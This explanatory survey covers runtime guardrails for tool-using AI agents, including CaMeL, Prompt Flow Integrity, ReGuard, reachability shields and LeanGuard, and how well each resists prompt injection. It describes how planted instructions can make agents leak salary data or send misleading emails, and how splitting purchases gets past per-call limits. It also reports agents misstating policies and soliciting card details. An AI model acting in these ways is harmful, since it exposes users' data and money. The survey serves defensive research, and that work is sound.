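Some of these differences help the software agent. A permission check can read an account balance exactly, while a car has to estimate its distance from a cyclist. Most tool calls can also wait a few seconds for a check.

Harm is harder to define for these agents than for self-driving cars, though. A collision is bad whatever the passenger wanted, but emailing a contract to a supplier could be the assigned task or a leak, depending on what the manager wanted. Attackers also make rare gaps more dangerous. A road condition that breaks a car's safety model may turn up once in a million miles, while an attacker who finds a similar gap in a permission check can use it every day.

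### Harm from permitted steps

Suppose an operator requires approval for purchases of $50 or more. An agent can still spend $490 without approval by making ten purchases of $49. The check fails in the same way as a shield that looks only one second ahead, because it applies to each purchase separately and doesn't account for their combined effect.

The same thing can happen with information. An assistant may have permission to read the firm's salary file, so it can answer the manager's questions, and to post news on the firm's public page. Each action is harmless alone, but by combining them the assistant can publish everyone's salary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns of a similar leak by email, in which a planted instruction makes an agent put sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandbox that permits email won't stop this kind of leak.

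A running total, like the one in the toner policy, prevents the overspending. With a daily budget of $200, the agent can make four $49 purchases but not a fifth. The actions the budget allows already form a simple safe-action set. Buying nothing leaves the total unchanged, so an agent within its budget always has a safe next action, and the check doesn't need to look further ahead.

The spending total must include purchases still in progress. If the agent has spent $147 and submits two $49 orders at once, a check that adds each order separately to $147 can allow both, even if the combined total of $245 exceeds the limit. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording each approved call before it runs. If the tool never reports whether the call succeeded, that part of the budget stays reserved.

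Their policies can also depend on the order of events. For example, an agent may have to look up a flight's details before cancelling it. In simplified notation, a rule against the salary leak could be:

```
forbid post_publicly when once(read_salary_file)
```

Here "once" means that the event happened earlier. The rule stops the leak, but it also blocks every harmless post for the rest of the session. After the model has read the file, software can't easily tell which of the model's sentences draw on it. An assistant that had to do both jobs would have to post the news before reading the file.

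A rule can also use the results of earlier tool calls. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The policy can't name the recipient in advance, and a list of permitted tools would allow a payment to anyone. Sapien's policy makes the agent list the past week's transactions first, then allows payments only to senders and for amounts on that list. The rule should also pair each amount with its sender, or someone who sent $1 could be refunded the $500 that someone else sent.

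### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, can track private data without treating everything the agent writes as private. It does this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls, including any branches and loops.
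2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the details that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the salary file's label lists only the manager and the accountant as readers, the policy blocks any public post that contains data from the file, because everyone could read it. The assistant can still post other news.

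A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never receives it, but it can corrupt the data the program uses. If the program extracts Bob's address from a set of messages, an attacker's message might supply a different one. The label marks that address as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy can block emails to it. The protection depends on accurate labels and suitable policies. If a policy allows outside text in the body of an email, the email can still contain a false statement.

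*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But in a later test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, even though there were no attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it. A stronger model might improve these plans. In another 17 tasks, both systems rejected the plan. The test didn't include an undefended agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

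CaMeL also requires extra computation and setup work. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task as an agent with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone has to document its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers this a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a fixed set of office tools, but less so for an agent that browses unfamiliar websites.

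CaMeL's policies still check one call at a time, so they would need a running total to stop the ten purchases. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. Its rules can require a later action, such as a new booking after every cancelled room.

A test of CaMeLoT used seven plans for handling computer security alerts, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the rules were chosen to be ones that CaMeL can't easily express. Checking a plan for a trip also can't establish whether the hotel will have a room, so the traveller could still end up without one.

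### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, also separate the agent that acts from the agent that reads untrusted text. The trusted agent receives a placeholder, such as #DATA0, instead of the text. An untrusted agent with few permissions reads the text and extracts what the trusted agent needs.

The trusted agent in Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) doesn't write its whole plan in advance, so it can adapt more easily than CaMeL. If the user asks it to install a program, it can request permission to follow the installation guide on a web page. PFI then shows the user the text and its source, and asks whether to trust it. PFI also asks before using untrusted data in a sensitive action, such as sending an email.

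PFI labels data by whether the user trusts it, so it only partly protects against the salary leak. Instructions on an attacker's web page can't make the trusted agent publish the file. But if the firm marks the file as trusted and the agent decides to post it without being asked, PFI raises no alert. CaMeL labels data with who is allowed to read it, which could stop that post.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models from 2024 on an adapted version of AgentDojo. With PFI, agents completed 55.67% of tasks without any attack succeeding, up from 27.84%. No attack succeeded against PFI, but the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI warned the user. That is generous to PFI, because users may approve an action despite a warning, and people in Anthropic's study approved many dangerous commands.

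PFI prompted the user 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a sensitive action. A prompt about emailing an accurate news summary would count as correct, and a user who saw many of these might stop reading them. PFI increased running time by 63% and token use by 91%, and both more than tripled on tasks that involved shell commands.

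### Learning to predict consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe a car and an online shopping cart with the same mathematics. Each state has a margin, which is negative once the agent has failed. For the car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the shopping cart, it is the budget minus the total price. The value of a state is:

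V(s) = the largest possible value, over all ways of acting from s, of the smallest margin that follows

If V(s) is negative, the agent can't avoid failing later, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart of up to ten items below $50 but could remove only five. Removing a cheap item lowers the total but can leave too few removals for the expensive ones. The guardrail, ReGuard, estimates whether an action leads to a state like this and, if so, replaces the action.

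ReGuard uses a small language model that learned both the estimates and the replacements by trial and error in simulators. It has no formal guarantee. In the driving test, it reached the goal safely 77.3% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a controller that received the exact positions as numbers. As a monitor, it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover.

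The driving test also shows why refusing is a poor fallback for a moving car. A guardrail that could only refuse actions had the fewest crashes, because the simulation ended whenever it refused. But the car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

The shopping result is much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept the total under $50 for seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o with no special training, while the small model that ReGuard started from did so for five. ReGuard also helped protect driving agents larger than the one it started from. This is evidence that one guardrail can work with several agents, but the roads, tools and definition of harm stayed the same. *SafeMCP* (2026) also predicts the state after each tool call, then withholds tools that could make that state unsafe.

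### Bounding the risk of a whole task

The shield in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) is probably the closest equivalent of a safe-action set for tool calls. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder and whether the user has confirmed the change. They also list the possible results of each type of tool call and mark the unsafe ones.

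Logs of earlier runs then show how often each result occurs. The software doesn't take these frequencies at face value, because a small sample can mislead. It considers every set of probabilities reasonably consistent with the logs and calculates:

risk(s, k) = the highest average of risk(s′, k − 1), over every permitted action and every such set of probabilities

Here k is the number of steps left and s′ is a possible next state. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a safe stop. If the risk for the whole task is too high, the software forbids additional actions until the risk falls below a chosen limit. The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence for any agent behind the shield, so an operator can switch to a new language model without recalculating the bound.

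Baheri and Wei tested two shields, which block actions judged unsafe, in a simulated file system. They used 4,000 logged runs in which the agent never took either of two destructive routes. The simpler shield relied on the observed frequencies and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent did harm every time. Their own shield treated any action missing from the logs as capable of producing any listed result, and blocked the dangerous actions. It blocked only about 4 of 96 combinations of state and action, and the adversarial agent did no harm.

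Seven agents then ran 150 tasks each, some containing prompt injections, and none did harm with the shield on. Without it, prompt injections succeeded against one Qwen model in 31 of 39 attempts. The shield stopped all of these and left that model's task success unchanged at 55.3%. A smaller model did better with the shield, because after a refusal it obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

The destructive routes did not appear in the logs, but the engineers had listed the harmful results in advance. If that list omits a possible harmful result, the guarantee fails. Engineers can use logs to discover that the chosen facts leave out something important, but not to confirm that those facts are complete. The method also assumes that stopping is always safe, which isn't true when a hotel booking is half changed.

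### What LeanGuard proves

LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, has rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's exact logical meaning, including any rules about earlier events. If information that a rule needs is missing or garbled, LeanGuard refuses the call.

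LeanGuard doesn't learn from data. For a customer service test, a language model helped draft 45 rules from written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the rules. The proof doesn't show that these rules match the policies. It also assumes that LeanGuard receives accurate information and that no important call bypasses it.

Without LeanGuard, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, over 278 simulated tasks each. With it, they made none, which follows from its design. The more useful result is that task success hardly changed when LeanGuard explained its refusals. It was 70.9%, compared with 72.7%, and the difference could be due to chance.

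In a second set of tests, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks, which come in the request itself, from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate of attacks hidden in content the agent reads fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the researchers had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because few of them required changes. On those tasks, ordinary success stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

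LeanGuard refused any call whose effects it couldn't determine. This happened 5,792 times in the second set of tests, and almost half of those calls were general shell commands. Refusing them is cautious, but a coding agent would get little done without a shell.

LeanGuard can also search for a permitted call close to the one it refused, as projection does for the cart. If an agent has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks for 70 more, LeanGuard can suggest 40, as long as the task allows a smaller amount. It found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong details. The researchers ran this search afterwards, so they don't know whether the suggestions would have helped the agents.

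### How much of the harm can a model describe?

Formal limits arguably suit software better than roads. A payment function takes an amount and a recipient in a fixed format, and Baheri and Wei point out that a file system responds to "delete" the same way whoever issues the command. Engineers can run a tool thousands of times on copies of real data without endangering anyone. They can also make some mistakes reversible by keeping old versions of files or holding outgoing emails for a few minutes. The case is weaker for actions that can't be undone, such as wired payments, which is why Baheri and Wei design their shield around preventing irreversible harm.

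The opposing view is that formal models leave out much of what makes an agent's actions harmful, such as the meaning of a message or whether someone really agreed to something. LeanGuard's results support this. In the second set of tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, and it had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The agents did harm through what they wrote, by misstating company policies, manipulating diagnoses and asking travellers for card details under false pretexts.

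LeanGuard also can't prove that a customer meant to approve an action, only that its records contain a matching approval. In the customer service tests, a separate language model stood in for the screen where customers confirm actions, and it made mistakes. For example, one approval left out the customer's limit on the payment.

Both views seem right about different parts of a tool call. Much of the possible harm from a payment depends on the amount and the recipient, which rules can check precisely, though they would still allow a payment for the wrong toner. For an email, rules can restrict the recipients, the attachments and the number of messages, but they can't guarantee that the text is true or tactful. An operator could use formal rules alone to approve routine payments, and hold emails to new recipients until someone has read them, provided there are few enough for that person to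 actually read.
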